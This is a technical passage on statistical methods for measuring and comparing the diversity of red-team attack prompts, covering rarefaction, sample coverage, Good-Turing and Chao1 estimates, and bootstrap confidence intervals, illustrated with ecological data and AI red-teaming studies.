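Researchers have begun to rarefy scores for text that language models write, although the two examples here concern conversations and social-media posts, not attacks. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations between copies of a model became less varied. They had three copies talk to each other for 1,000 rounds with no set topic, and ran this three times for each of five models.

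They divided the messages of each run into an early, a middle and a late third, and cut the text into blocks of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). From each third they drew ten blocks without replacement, embedded them, computed the Vendi score with a cosine kernel and divided it by ten. They repeated this 200 times and averaged the results. The mean fell from 0.7163 in the early third to 0.6959 in the late third, a difference of 0.0204 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.038. Ten blocks were therefore about as diverse as 7.2 completely distinct blocks in the early third and 7.0 in the late third.

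All the sets have ten blocks of equal length, so neither the number of items nor their length can produce the difference, and dividing by ten does not distort the comparison. Kong and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling models and runs, of which there were only 15, instead of counting the 200 draws as 200 observations. The fall is small, and ten short fragments give little information about rare topics. In a separate analysis of word use, without embeddings, the change was larger, from 2.4 effective topics to 1.6.

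Rarefied scores are comparable only at the same m. In another part of their paper, Kong and colleagues scored sets of 20 chunks of 100 tokens from conversations that began with a question from Reddit. The models averaged 0.249, or about five effective chunks out of 20. Much of the gap between 0.249 and 0.70 probably comes from the number and length of the pieces, although the conversations and some of the models also differed.

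Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, rarefied the entropy of word frequencies in 214 observations from Moltbook, a social platform where AI agents post. The observations were from April and May and had at most 750 posts each. In May, when the number of posts varied, its correlation with raw entropy was 0.94. The smallest observation had 703 tokens in its stored word counts, so Kopteva drew 703 tokens from every observation, 50 times, and averaged the entropies. The mean rarefied entropy fell from 6.297 bits in April to 6.137 in May, equivalent to going from about 79 equally common words to 70.

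Six observations in May had 300 posts or fewer. When Kopteva left them out, the change in raw entropy from April to May switched from a fall of 0.035 bits to a rise of 0.050 bits, which shows that a few small samples can determine the direction of a raw comparison. Rarefied entropy fell either way, by 0.160 bits with the six observations and 0.172 bits without them.

Rarefaction may not be the only reason for this result, however. Kopteva had stored only the 200 most frequent words of each observation, so the rarefied entropy ignores rare words, which are the main reason raw entropy depends on sample size. The draws were also with replacement, which lowers the smallest observation's score by roughly 0.2 bits more than a large one's. Because there were so few sparse observations, this would change the May average by only about 0.01 bits.

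### Does rarefaction waste data?

The best-known criticism of rarefaction came from microbiology, where researchers count DNA sequences from many bacterial species and the number of sequences varies widely between samples. A common practice was to cut every sample to the size of the smallest by taking one random subset. McMurdie and Holmes (2014), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, called this inadmissible, arguing that it throws away valid data, drops samples that are too small, and adds random noise. In their simulations, it made real differences in species abundance harder to detect. They recommended statistical models of the full counts instead.

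Patrick Schloss reran the simulations in 2024 and defended the practice in its original form. He distinguished rarefying, which takes one random subset, from rarefaction, which averages over many subsets and so uses all the data. He also argued that several choices in the 2014 simulations had made the method look worse than it was, including the choice to ignore cases where sample size differs systematically between groups.

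For prompt sets, the objection about noise applies only to estimates from a single subset. For example, a random sample of 50 prompts from attacker B contains 12.9 types on average. If a researcher collected 200 prompts and estimated this average from one random subset of 50, the estimate would have a standard deviation of 2.4 types across repetitions of the whole experiment. Averaging over all subsets of 50 reduces the standard deviation to 1.1. Using one subset wastes most of the data and is unnecessary, because the formula or a few hundred draws take very little computation.

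Converting counts to shares, a common alternative to rarefaction in microbiology, does not correct diversity scores for sample size. Hill numbers are already calculated from shares, and their plug-in estimates still depend on sample size. The case Schloss raised is the normal one in red-teaming, because attackers differ in their success rates.

Comparing sets at an equal size loses data when one set is small. If one attacker has only 20 successes, either every attacker is compared at 20 or that attacker is dropped. Kopteva faced the same choice, and a check at 5,000 tokens per observation excluded five of the 214. Plotting a curve for each attacker reduces the loss, because each curve can continue to that attacker's full sample size, even past the sizes the others reach.

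Chao and colleagues also extend the shorter curves by estimating what more sampling would find. They recommend comparing at the size of the largest sample or at twice the size of the smallest, whichever is larger, so that no data go unused. In a study of ants at five altitudes in Costa Rica, with 150 to 599 plots per site, the comparison size was 599 plots. They advise caution when extending beyond twice the original size at order 0, but consider longer extensions safe at orders 1 and 2. Extending B from 20 prompts to 200 to match A would therefore be a poor way to compare type counts.

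McMurdie and Holmes's argument about detecting differences still holds for testing which attack types one attacker uses more than another. If a type makes up 3% of one attacker's 2,000 successes and 1% of another's 500, all 2,500 prompts help show whether the difference is real. Cutting the larger set to 500 would only weaken the test. A type's observed share has the same expected value at any sample size, so it doesn't need rarefaction, which is for scores that change with sample size.

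## Sample coverage and estimates of unseen attack types

Twenty prompts can include nearly all of one attacker's attack types but only some of another's, so two sets of equal size may differ in completeness. Sample coverage measures completeness as the share of an attacker's output that belongs to types already in the set. If attacker A uses ten types equally often and nine have appeared, coverage is 0.9, and the next prompt has a 10% chance of being a new type. Statisticians call this 10% the missing mass.

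Coverage is the share of an attacker's output that belongs to types found in the sample. Twenty prompts from attacker B contain on average 18% of its types, but those types produce 81% of its output. *Quantifying sample completeness and comparing diversities among assemblages* (Chao, Kubota and colleagues, 2020) derives both figures from one formula, which weights each type by its probability raised to the power q. Setting q = 0 gives the share of types seen, and q = 1 gives the coverage. The figure for q = 2 depends mostly on the common types and would be 98% for this set. Some red-teaming papers use "coverage" to mean the share of types seen, as Wang and colleagues do for their grid of risk categories and attack styles. They can calculate that share exactly because they know the number of cells in the grid.

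High coverage does not mean high variety. An attacker that always writes the same prompt has a coverage of 1 after a single prompt.

If the true probabilities are known, the expected coverage of m independent prompts is

C(m) = 1 − Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^m.

Each term in the sum is the probability of a type multiplied by the chance that all m prompts miss it. At 20 prompts, the expected coverage is 0.88 for A and 0.81 for B.

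### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing found during his wartime codebreaking that coverage can be estimated from the sample alone, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. If f₁ is the number of singletons in a set of n prompts, the Good-Turing estimate of coverage is

1 − f₁/n.

A set of 20 prompts with four singletons therefore has an estimated coverage of 0.80. A singleton is the only prompt of its type, so f₁/n is the share of prompts whose type does not appear in the rest of the set. The estimate works because, when the prompts are independent draws, each one is as likely to be new to the others as a fresh prompt would be. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, gives this as an exact identity, in which the average share of singletons in n + 1 draws equals the average missing mass after n draws.

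The estimate really describes a set of n − 1 prompts, so it puts the coverage slightly too low. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the average error is at most 1/n. For A at 20 prompts, the average estimate is 0.865 and the true figure is 0.878. Chao and colleagues use a refined version that includes f₂, the number of types seen exactly twice:

1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂).

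With the average counts, this gives 0.878 for A and 0.810 for B, both correct to three decimal places.

The estimate from a single set can still be inaccurate. At 20 prompts, the typical error of the Good-Turing estimate is about 0.14 for A and 0.10 for B, both larger than the 0.07 gap between their coverages. At 200 prompts, B's typical error falls to about 0.03. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also cites a guarantee that holds for any source, however many rare types it has. With 95% probability, the singleton share is within 1/n + 2.42√(ln 80/n) of the missing mass. This margin is too loose for most prompt sets, since it is 0.36 at 200 prompts and reaches 0.05 only at about 10,000.

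### Comparing attackers at equal coverage

Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, argue that equal-size samples can misrepresent how much richer one community is than another, because a sample large enough for the poorer community may be too small for the richer one. Suppose a third attacker has 20 equally likely types, twice as many as A. With 20 prompts each, the expected numbers of types seen are 12.8 for the third attacker and 8.8 for A, a ratio of only 1.5. The third attacker needs 41 prompts to match A's coverage of 0.88, and it is then expected to show 17.6 types, twice as many as A. Chao and colleagues prove that this doubling holds at equal coverage for Hill numbers of every order.

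Their remedy is to rarefy each set to the same coverage. The table applies it to A and B.

| Attacker | Prompts | Expected coverage | Expected types |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.88 | 8.8 |
| B | 20 | 0.81 | 7.8 |
| A | 25 | 0.93 | 9.3 |
| B | 200 | 0.93 | 29.3 |

At a coverage of 0.93, B has 3.2 times as many types as A, which is closer to the true ratio of 4.4 than the 2.9 found at 200 prompts each. The change in ranking also appears with fewer prompts when the sets are compared at equal coverage. The curves cross at a coverage of about 0.815, which takes 16 prompts from A and 22 from B, whereas curves plotted against set size cross at 30 prompts from each. Chao and colleagues report that for type counts, the two kinds of curve always cross the same number of times. At orders 1 and 2 the numbers can differ. In the spider data, the order-2 curves cross twice when plotted against coverage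 but never when plotted against size.

The effect can be large in real data. Chao and Jost list beetle counts from two forest sites at Osa, one in second growth and one in old growth. By the refined estimate, the second-growth sample has a coverage of 0.93 and the old-growth sample only 0.65, since 84 of its 112 species are singletons. Rarefying from the published counts gives:

| Basis of comparison | Second growth | Old growth |
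|---|---|---|
| All beetles (976 and 237) | 140 species | 112 species |
| Equal size (237 each) | 70 species | 112 species |
| Equal coverage of 0.65 (55 and 237) | 31 species | 112 species |

The second-growth site has more species in the raw counts. At equal sample size, the old-growth site leads by 42 species, and at equal coverage it leads by 81. For the spiders, choosing between equal size and equal coverage hardly affects the species counts, because the logged sample, when rarefied to 168 spiders, has the same 93% coverage as the other sample.

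### Stopping once new failures are rare

Researchers who can still collect prompts could skip rarefaction by sampling each attacker until every set reaches the same coverage, as Chao and Jost recommend. But someone who checks the coverage estimate after every prompt and stops as soon as it passes 0.95 will tend to stop when the set happens to have few singletons (attack types seen only once).

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an upper bound on the probability that the next output contains a failure of a kind not yet seen. The bound stays valid however often the tester checks the results. For a red-team attacker with fixed settings, this probability is its success rate multiplied by the missing mass among its successes. If B succeeds on 4% of attempts and has a missing mass of about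 0.19 after 20 successes, the probability is about 0.04 × 0.19, or 0.8% per attempt.

The method tests each candidate value u of the missing mass with an imaginary gambler, who bets that the true value is lower. The gambler gains money on each output that shows no new kind of failure and loses money on each output that does. Once the gambler has made enough, the method rules out u as too high. Because the missing mass shrinks during testing, the calculation combines bets that start at different times. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the resulting bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated looks, and even tighter than an uncorrected one, which is valid only if the tester fixes the sample size beforehand.

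The basic guarantee requires that inputs be drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and that a failure already seen never count as new again as the history grows. A fixed similarity threshold meets the second condition, but cluster labels that change with each re-run may not. Li and colleagues also target the tasks that users will bring after release. A coverage of 0.99 for one attacker describes only that attacker's output, not what users or other attackers might try.

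### The Chao1 estimate of total types

A missing mass of 10% could be one type or thousands. Ecologists often estimate the number of unseen types with a formula called Chao1:

total types ≈ types seen + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂).

If no type appears exactly twice, f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 replaces the last fraction. The table uses the average counts for A and B.

| Set | Types seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated unseen | Chao1 total | True total |
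|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 20 prompts | 8.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| B, 20 prompts | 7.8 | 3.9 | 0.7 | 9.8 | 17.6 | 44 |
| B, 200 prompts | 29.3 | 14.8 | 7.4 | 14.7 | 44.0 | 44 |

Chao1 is generally a lower bound. Let wᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)^n be the chance that type i is still unseen, and let oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). The expected number of singletons is nΣwᵢoᵢ, and the expected number of types seen twice is n(n − 1)/2 × Σwᵢoᵢ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σwᵢoᵢ)² is at most Σwᵢ × Σwᵢoᵢ². Rearranging shows that Σwᵢ, the expected number of unseen types, is at least the Chao1 term calculated from the expected counts. They are equal only when all contributing types have the same probability.

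Chao1 is so accurate for B at 200 prompts because the four common types have all appeared many times, so they add nothing to f₁ or f₂, and the 40 rare types are equally likely. At 20 prompts, the common types account for about three-quarters of the types seen twice, which makes the estimate of unseen types too low.

Estimates from individual samples also vary widely around these averages. If a set of 20 prompts has four singletons and one type seen twice, the estimated number of unseen types is 7.6. A second type seen twice would halve the estimate to 3.8. Even at 200 prompts, the standard error for B is about ten types.

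Chao1's error is much larger when the rare types have unequal probabilities. Suppose B's rare 20% were split evenly between 20 types with probability 0.005 and 2,000 types with probability 0.00005. At 200 prompts, the average counts give a Chao1 total of about 134, but the attacker has 2,024 types. The Good-Turing estimate of coverage is still right, at 0.86. Coverage is easier to estimate than the number of types because thousands of extremely rare types barely change it.

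### Which Hill numbers can be estimated

Haegeman and colleagues show that Chao1 can misrank communities by number of species. Among their three artificial communities, its estimate for the one with the fewest species was almost ten times its estimate for the one with the most. They also calculated the lowest and highest Hill numbers consistent with a sample. The lower estimate, which equals Chao1 at order 0, assumes that unseen species are about as rare as the rarest ones seen. The upper estimate assumes that each unseen species has a single member in the whole community.

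For an artificial community of a million species, the two estimates were almost equal at orders above 1, even with a sample of 100, but far apart below order 1, even with a sample of a million. At order 1, the gap depended on sample and community size. At order 2, the estimates are identical because an unbiased estimate of the sum of squared probabilities exists. The paper recommends preferring orders 1 and 2 based on these results.

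The case against order 0 is stronger for attackers because the upper estimate depends on the size of the whole community. An attacker can keep writing prompts indefinitely, so that estimate has no useful limit.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which the estimate of the missing mass is close to the true value but the estimate of unseen types is far too low. A language model answered the same question 15 times, and its answers were grouped into six meanings, which appeared 8, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is 3/15 = 0.20. The true value was 0.21 in the assumed distribution, which had 21 unseen meanings. Chao1 without the (n − 1)/n factor gives 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 unseen meanings. Vipulanandan et al. call this an overshoot because they compare it with the 1.03 new meanings expected in the next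 five answers, but Chao1 is meant to estimate all the unseen meanings.

The close match for the missing mass was partly luck, because with 15 draws from such a distribution the estimate is typically off by more than 0.1. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves the estimate towards 0.5 when singletons make up much of the sample. The correction gives 0.204 in the example, and in their experiments with synthetic data it estimated missing mass about as well as Good-Turing did.

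### How far a curve can be extended

Chao1 also supplies the upper limit that a curve of type counts approaches when extended beyond the data. Given the average counts for 20 prompts from B, Chao and colleagues' formula predicts 10.9 types at 40 prompts, where the true expected count is 11.3, and 17.3 types at 200 prompts, where it is 29.3. The larger error at 200 prompts fits their advice to extend type counts to no more than twice the original sample size.

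At order 1 they extend the curve to the whole source, using a separate estimator of entropy. For B at 20 prompts, this gives about 8.9 effective types, which is much closer to the true 10.5 than the plug-in estimate of 6.0 but still 15% too low. They call the estimator nearly unbiased, but that applies to large samples, and 20 prompts is a small sample for an attacker with 44 types.

### Clustering can remove or invent singletons

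All these estimates depend on singletons, which clustering may remove. DBSCAN, with its default minimum of five points, labels isolated prompts as noise. If the researcher discards the noise, no singletons remain and the estimated coverage is always 1. For B at 200 prompts, the count would be about four clusters and Chao1 would add nothing to it, although the true coverage is 0.93 and B has 44 types.

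Keeping each isolated prompt as its own type avoids this but can create false singletons, because a reworded prompt may fall just outside its cluster. If a researcher has 200 prompts from A and the encoder separates 20 of them from their types and from each other, the set appears to have 30 types, 20 of them singletons. The estimated coverage falls from 1 to 0.90 and, with no type seen exactly twice, Chao1 gives about 219 types instead of 10.

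*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) has this problem when it estimates how many units of text repeated sampling has yet to find. It clusters text by wording, which separates paraphrases, so it treats its missing-mass curves as upper bounds on novelty. Likewise, if separated paraphrases are the main clustering error in a prompt set, the Good-Turing estimate of coverage is conservative, but Chao1 is no longer a lower bound on the number of types.

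Microbiologists have a similar problem because errors in reading DNA create false species, most of which are singletons. Chiu and Chao's *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* replaces the observed number of singletons with an estimate based on the types seen more often, which removes much of the upward bias. This could work for prompts if the larger clusters are reliable. A simpler check is to read the singletons, since a set of 200 prompts may have only 15 of them.

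### Attackers that learn

Good-Turing assumes that every prompt comes from the same source. An attacker breaks this assumption if it learns during a run or builds new prompts from its earlier successes.

Tava's results illustrate the risk. The untrained attackers' 20 successes fall into three families, one of them seen only once, so the estimated coverage is 0.95 and Chao1 adds no families. Yet the later successes covered seven families, perhaps because the attackers had begun to change. The estimates from the 20 successes could at best describe the untrained attackers.

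Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a loop in which a system generates candidates, a verifier accepts some of them, and the system retrains on the accepted ones. They show that Good-Turing estimates how much of the current system's output is missing from the current batch. Further discovery depends on how much of that output is valid and has never appeared in any batch. A type found in the first round but absent from the fifth batch counts as unseen in that batch, even though it has already been found.

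The loop can also stop finding new types while many remain. In Avestimehr and colleagues' simplified model, if an accepted item scores one point higher than an undiscovered one in every round, its relative probability is multiplied by e^η each time, where η sets the strength of the feedback. With η = 0.5, the item would gain a 148-fold advantage after ten rounds. The missing mass could then be close to zero because the system has almost stopped producing anything new. If each update also pulls the system back towards a fixed starting distribution, the advantage stays bounded, and with a pull strength of 0.5 it would never exceed 2.7-fold. Avestimehr and colleagues say that the model does not represent the full dynamics of training a neural network. Many red-team attackers also receive a reward for novelty, which would counteract the advantage of accepted items.

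A researcher can still measure the coverage of a learning attacker by freezing it at one point in training and drawing a new batch of independent prompts. The result applies only to that version. To describe the whole training procedure, the researcher needs several separate training runs and should count each type once per run, as ecologists count each species once per plot.

A version of Chao1 uses runs in place of prompts. Suppose five runs find 12 types, of which four appear in only one run and three in exactly two. The estimated number of unseen types is (4/5) × 4²/(2 × 3), or about 2.1. This estimate is rough with so few runs, but the method doesn't assume that prompts within a run are independent.

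### Archives that keep only new prompts

Some attackers archive their successful prompts and reject any new prompt too similar to one already there, so nearly every archived prompt is a singleton. If 200 archived prompts are all different types, the estimated coverage is 0 and Chao1 gives about 20,000 types, even if the attacker can produce far fewer. Removing near-duplicates before scoring, as Hu and colleagues did, has a similar but milder effect.

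The archive does not include how often the filter rejected a prompt. A researcher who records every success and the archived type it matched can apply the usual formulas to the full list, provided the attacker did not change. If it did change, the share of recent successes that entered the archive still indicates how often the attacker now finds something new. For a fixed attacker B with 200 recorded successes, each of its next few successes has about a 7% chance of entering the archive, which matches its missing mass of 0.07.

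Wei and colleagues report 47 unique vulnerabilities from prompts that their system generated or refined during the run, and they measure novelty against seed prompts, public benchmarks and known attack families. Calculating coverage or Chao1 would also require a count of how often the search found each vulnerability. If all 47 are distinct, the target had at least that many weaknesses, but we can't estimate from the total alone how many the search missed.

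## Bootstrap intervals for diversity scores

A rarefied score or coverage estimate comes from one set of prompts, and a second set from the same attacker would give a slightly different figure. A confidence interval is a range that allows for this variation. When there is no formula for the interval, researchers often use the bootstrap, which draws new sets from the original set as if it were the source. The standard bootstrap works badly for diversity scores because the new sets contain duplicates.

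### The percentile interval

For a set of n prompts, the standard bootstrap works as follows:

1. Draw n prompts at random from the set, putting each one back before the next draw, so that the same prompt can appear several times.
2. Compute the score of this new set, called a resample.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a few thousand times.
4. Sort the scores. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile is the 95% percentile interval.

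If an attacker succeeds on 40 of 200 attempts, the resampled success rates average 20%, and the interval runs from about 14.5% to 25.5%. The bootstrap works here because a resample has, on average, the same success rate as the set, just as the set has, on average, the same rate as the source. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses 10,000 resamples and notes that this number affects only the precision of the percentiles. More resamples add no data, so a test with 45 questions still gives a wide interval.

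### Why duplicates lower a diversity score

Suppose all n prompts in a set are completely dissimilar, so that the number of types, the Vendi score and the order-2 score all equal n. A resample misses a given prompt with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 1/e (37%) when n is large. It therefore contains about 63% of the types, the same share that *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference* (2022) gives for any data.

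The Vendi score falls further because the remaining prompts are no longer equally common. If prompt i appears kᵢ times, the eigenvalues are kᵢ/n and the entropy is

ln n − (1/n) Σ kᵢ ln kᵢ.

For large n, kᵢ follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. It is 0 or 1 with probability 0.368 each, 2 with probability 0.184, 3 with probability 0.061, and so on. Then the average of k ln k is 0.573, so the Vendi score is about n·e^(−0.573), or 0.56n.

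At order 2, the score is n² / Σ kᵢ². The Poisson distribution has mean 1 and variance 1, so the average of kᵢ² is 1 + 1² = 2. The sum is therefore about 2n, and the score is about n/2.

For 200 completely dissimilar prompts, the intervals are:

| Score | Observed set | Average resample | 95% percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 200 | 127 | 118 to 135 |
| Vendi score, order 1 | 200 | 113 | 104 to 122 |
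| Vendi score, order 2 | 200 | 100 | 91 to 111 |

None of the intervals contains the observed score of 200.

The same thing happens with less extreme sets. Suppose 200 prompts from attacker B contain the four common types and 25 rare ones. Of the rare types, 14 appear once, eight appear twice, two appear three times and one appears four times. A resample has a 37% chance of missing each type that appears once and a 13% chance of missing each type that appears twice. Resamples have about 23 types on average, and the percentile interval runs from about 19 to 27, which excludes both the 29 types observed and B's true total of 44.

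The error also doesn't cancel when a researcher subtracts one attacker's score from another's. With 50 prompts each, attacker B's set has 12.9 types on average and attacker A's has 9.9. In resamples of those sets, the averages are 9.9 and 9.6, so B's lead shrinks from 2.9 types to 0.2.

Resampling affects average pairwise distance much less. Two prompts in a resample are copies of the same original with probability 1/n, so the average falls by a fraction 1/n, the same size as the self-pair error described earlier. Nearest-neighbour distance falls much more, because about 63% of the prompts in a large resample have an exact copy in it and therefore a distance of 0.

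Researchers in other fields have run into the same problem. Kamvar (2025) warns in the manual page for *diversity_boot*, a function in the genetics package poppr, that the average resampled diversity is often much lower than the observed value. *Local White Matter Architecture Defines Functional Brain Dynamics* (2018) avoids the standard bootstrap for a statistic based on distances between brain scans, because duplicates put zeros in the distance matrices and raise the estimate.

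One possible fix is to draw larger resamples. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) uses resamples of 15,823 images, so that each contains about 10,000 different ones, to compute an interval for an image quality measure that gets worse with fewer images. This corrects the number of distinct items, but the copies would still distort a Vendi score. If all the images were completely dissimilar, the resample would score about 8,900 instead of 10,000.

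### Drawing subsets without replacement

Subsets drawn without replacement, as in rarefaction, never include the same item twice. *Big Meaning* (2025) uses them to estimate how many different themes readers would find in a growing set of news articles, because drawing with replacement would make the count too low.

The spread of scores among subsets of size m is not a confidence interval, because the subsets all come from the same n prompts. Chao and colleagues distinguish this spread from the variance between new samples from the source. When m is close to n, the spread is much too small. When m is small, it can be too large, because the rarefied score is an average over many subsets and varies less than the score of a single subset.

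A scaling factor can correct for this. *Cheap subsampling bootstrap confidence intervals with applications to longitudinal causal inference* (2025) multiplies the spread by

√(m/(n − m)).

The factor m/(n − m) is exact for a simple average. If single observations have variance σ², the averages of subsets of size m have variance of approximately σ²(n − m)/(mn) around the full set's average. The full set's average has variance σ²/n around the true average, and the factor is the ratio of this variance to the subset variance. *Big Meaning* also corrects the spread for the limited number of articles.

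The factor is only approximate for diversity scores. The table shows how well it holds with type counts for B, where 200 prompts are rarefied to three sizes. All figures are standard deviations.

| Subset size | Spread among subsets of one set | Scaled spread | Actual variation of the rarefied count between sets of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 190 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

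The unscaled spread is nearly twice the actual variation at 50 prompts and less than a third of it at 190. The scaled spread is close to the actual variation at 50 and somewhat too large at the other sizes, so subsets of at most half the set are safer.

A researcher who has rarefied a Vendi score can reuse the subsets to get an approximate 95% interval, which is the rarefied score plus or minus 1.96 times the scaled spread of the subset scores. The interval is for the expected score of m prompts from the source, not for the diversity of the whole source. It assumes that the prompts are independent and that the uncertainty shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

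For attackers A and B, each with 200 prompts rarefied to 50, A's count barely varies and B's has a standard deviation of 1.1, so B's lead of 2.9 types has an interval from about 0.7 to 5.1. The standard bootstrap would have shrunk the lead to almost nothing.

### Correcting the bias or modelling the source

Another approach uses the resamples to estimate the bias. If resamples of B's set average 23 types when the set has 29, the set itself may have about six fewer types than the source. Reflecting the percentile interval around the observed 29 moves it from 19–27 to 31–39. This is closer to the true value of 44 but still misses it, because the resamples contain no information about types missing from the set. The correction works better at order 1, where it raises B's typical score at 200 prompts from 9.3 to about 10.0, compared with a true value of 10.5.

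Palma, Zocchi and colleagues (2022), in *New confidence interval methods for Shannon index*, tested several interval methods for entropy on simulated communities. They drew 1,000 samples from each community and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the true entropy. The best method was the bootstrap-t, which divides each resample's deviation from the observed score by that resample's own standard error. It then uses the distribution of these ratios to place the interval. Like the reflection above, it moves the interval up when resamples score too low. Palma and colleagues recommend it only for communities with a structure like the one in their study.

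Chao and colleagues instead resample from a model of the source that includes types the sample missed, since a new sample could contain some of them. They usually estimate the number of missing types with Chao1. The variance of the diversity scores across the resamples is then used to build an interval around the original estimate.

In a simplified version for B's 29 types, the Chao1 estimate is about 12 unseen types, and the estimated coverage is 0.93. The model assigns the remaining 7% of the output to the 12 unseen types, or about 0.6% each, and reduces the shares of the observed types to a total of 93%. Resamples of 200 prompts from this model have about 30 types, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The interval around the observed 29 is about 24 to 34, which contains 29.3, the average number of types in B's sets.

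This method needs type labels. It can't be applied directly to a Vendi score because the embeddings of unseen prompts are unknown. It also depends on Chao1, whose estimate of the number of types is far too low for attackers with thousands of extremely rare types. An interval for the total number of types would then also be far too low, but the error would have much less effect on an interval for the expected number of types in 200 prompts.

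### Prompts, behaviours and runs as sampling units

All the methods above treat prompts as independent draws. As with rarefaction, this assumption fails when prompts share a target behaviour or a training run. Resampling prompts one at a time then makes the interval too narrow. Resampling the independently drawn units, such as behaviours or whole runs, along with all their prompts corrects this.

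Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard formula to show the size of the effect on rates and averages. If n prompts come in groups of m, they are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent prompts, where ρ is the correlation between prompts in the same group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is only 29% of n. For 26 behaviours with eight attacks each, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce 208 prompts to about 46, and an interval that ignored the groups would be less than half as wide as it should be. The formula doesn't apply exactly to diversity scores, but ignoring the groups normally makes their intervals too narrow as well.

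The right unit depends on how the prompts were written. If an expert sends a hundred probes, each based on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. The same applies to an attacker that learns as it goes, and a second trial would have to start from the beginning. Kaur also shows that published figures can leave the unit unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response rated more harmful than a fixed refusal, but the test sampled five responses per prompt. The figures give a rate per prompt, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but no rate per response.

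*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) measures how often AI search engines cite particular websites. It resamples whole responses, which keeps citations from the same response together, and recalculates the citation shares each time. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, resamples whole questions and varies the calibration that turns its comparisons into scores. Its intervals, unlike most, therefore include some of the uncertainty in the scoring method.

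The choice of unit can differ within a paper. In the conversation study by Kong and colleagues, some error bars are calculated as if 60 ten-round segments were independent, although the segments come from three runs of 20 each. The study's regressions for diversity within a run do allow for correlation between segments from the same run. If that correlation were 0.5, the 60 segments would provide about as much information as six independent ones, and error bars that ignore the correlation would be about a third of the correct width.

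With only three runs, resampling whole runs is unreliable too. An expected 1 in 27 resamples, or 3.7%, consist of the lowest-scoring run drawn three times, and another 3.7% consist of the highest-scoring run drawn three times. Both shares exceed the 2.5% cut from each end, so the 95% percentile interval for the average extends from the lowest score to the highest. Three independent runs all fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so this interval contains the median only 75% of the time.

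Resampling behaviours can also bring back the duplicate problem. If the score pools all the prompts, a behaviour drawn twice contributes two copies of each of its prompts. Drawing half the behaviours without replacement avoids this, with a scaling factor of 1. A score calculated separately for each behaviour and then averaged is not affected, because prompts are never compared with their copies.

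### Intervals for a difference

Researchers often compare two intervals by checking whether they overlap. Chao and colleagues note that if two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level, but that overlapping intervals do not rule out a difference. Suppose two independent scores are 0.84 and 0.90, each with a margin of 0.04. Their intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.88. The margin for the difference is √(0.04² + 0.04²), or 0.057, so the interval for the difference runs from 0.003 to 0.117 and excludes zero.

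If both attackers wrote prompts for the same behaviours, a paired interval is usually narrower, because some behaviours allow more varied attacks than others, whichever attacker writes them. The researcher resamples behaviours, keeps both attackers' prompts for each one drawn, and calculates the difference for each resample. If the two attackers' average distances vary equally across behaviours and have a correlation of 0.8, the paired interval is about 45% as wide as one that treats the two sets of behaviours as unrelated. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) pairs data in this way to compare a model's accuracy on two versions of the same questions.

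### Tava's attack diversity retention

Tava uses a paired interval to test whether training reduced an attacker's variety. Each of the three runs had 12 rounds, and each round trained the attacker twice and the target once. At several points the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of the 26 test behaviours. The main measure, attack diversity retention, is the trained attacker's average distance within a behaviour, summed over behaviours, divided by the same sum for the untrained attacker. A retention of 0.75 means that a quarter of the original distance was lost. One behaviour was dropped because the untrained attacker wrote too few valid attacks for it, leaving 25.

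Each of 2,000 resamples draws behaviours with replacement and uses the same behaviours for both attackers. Suppose there were only two behaviours, with distances of 0.30 and 0.20 before training and 0.15 and 0.16 after it. Retention would be 0.31/0.50, or 0.62. A resample with the first behaviour twice would give 0.30/0.60, or 0.50, and one with the second twice would give 0.32/0.40, or 0.80. Repeating a behaviour does not create zero distances, because each distance compares only the eight original attacks on one behaviour. Each resample keeps those eight attacks together because they form 28 pairs, and the 700 pairs from 25 behaviours are far from independent.

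Before training, Tava set a criterion for reduced diversity. Both the retention and its whole 95% interval had to be below 0.75. The attacker also had to remain effective, with its first attack on each behaviour succeeding at least ten percentage points more often than before training. Further conditions limited invalid attacks and the target's refusals of harmless requests. The checks gave these results:

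| Round | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 0.84 (0.77–0.93) | 0.79 (0.71–0.87) |
| 8 | 0.67 (0.59–0.754) | 0.77 (0.69–0.88) | 0.79 (0.70–0.89) |
| 12 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) |

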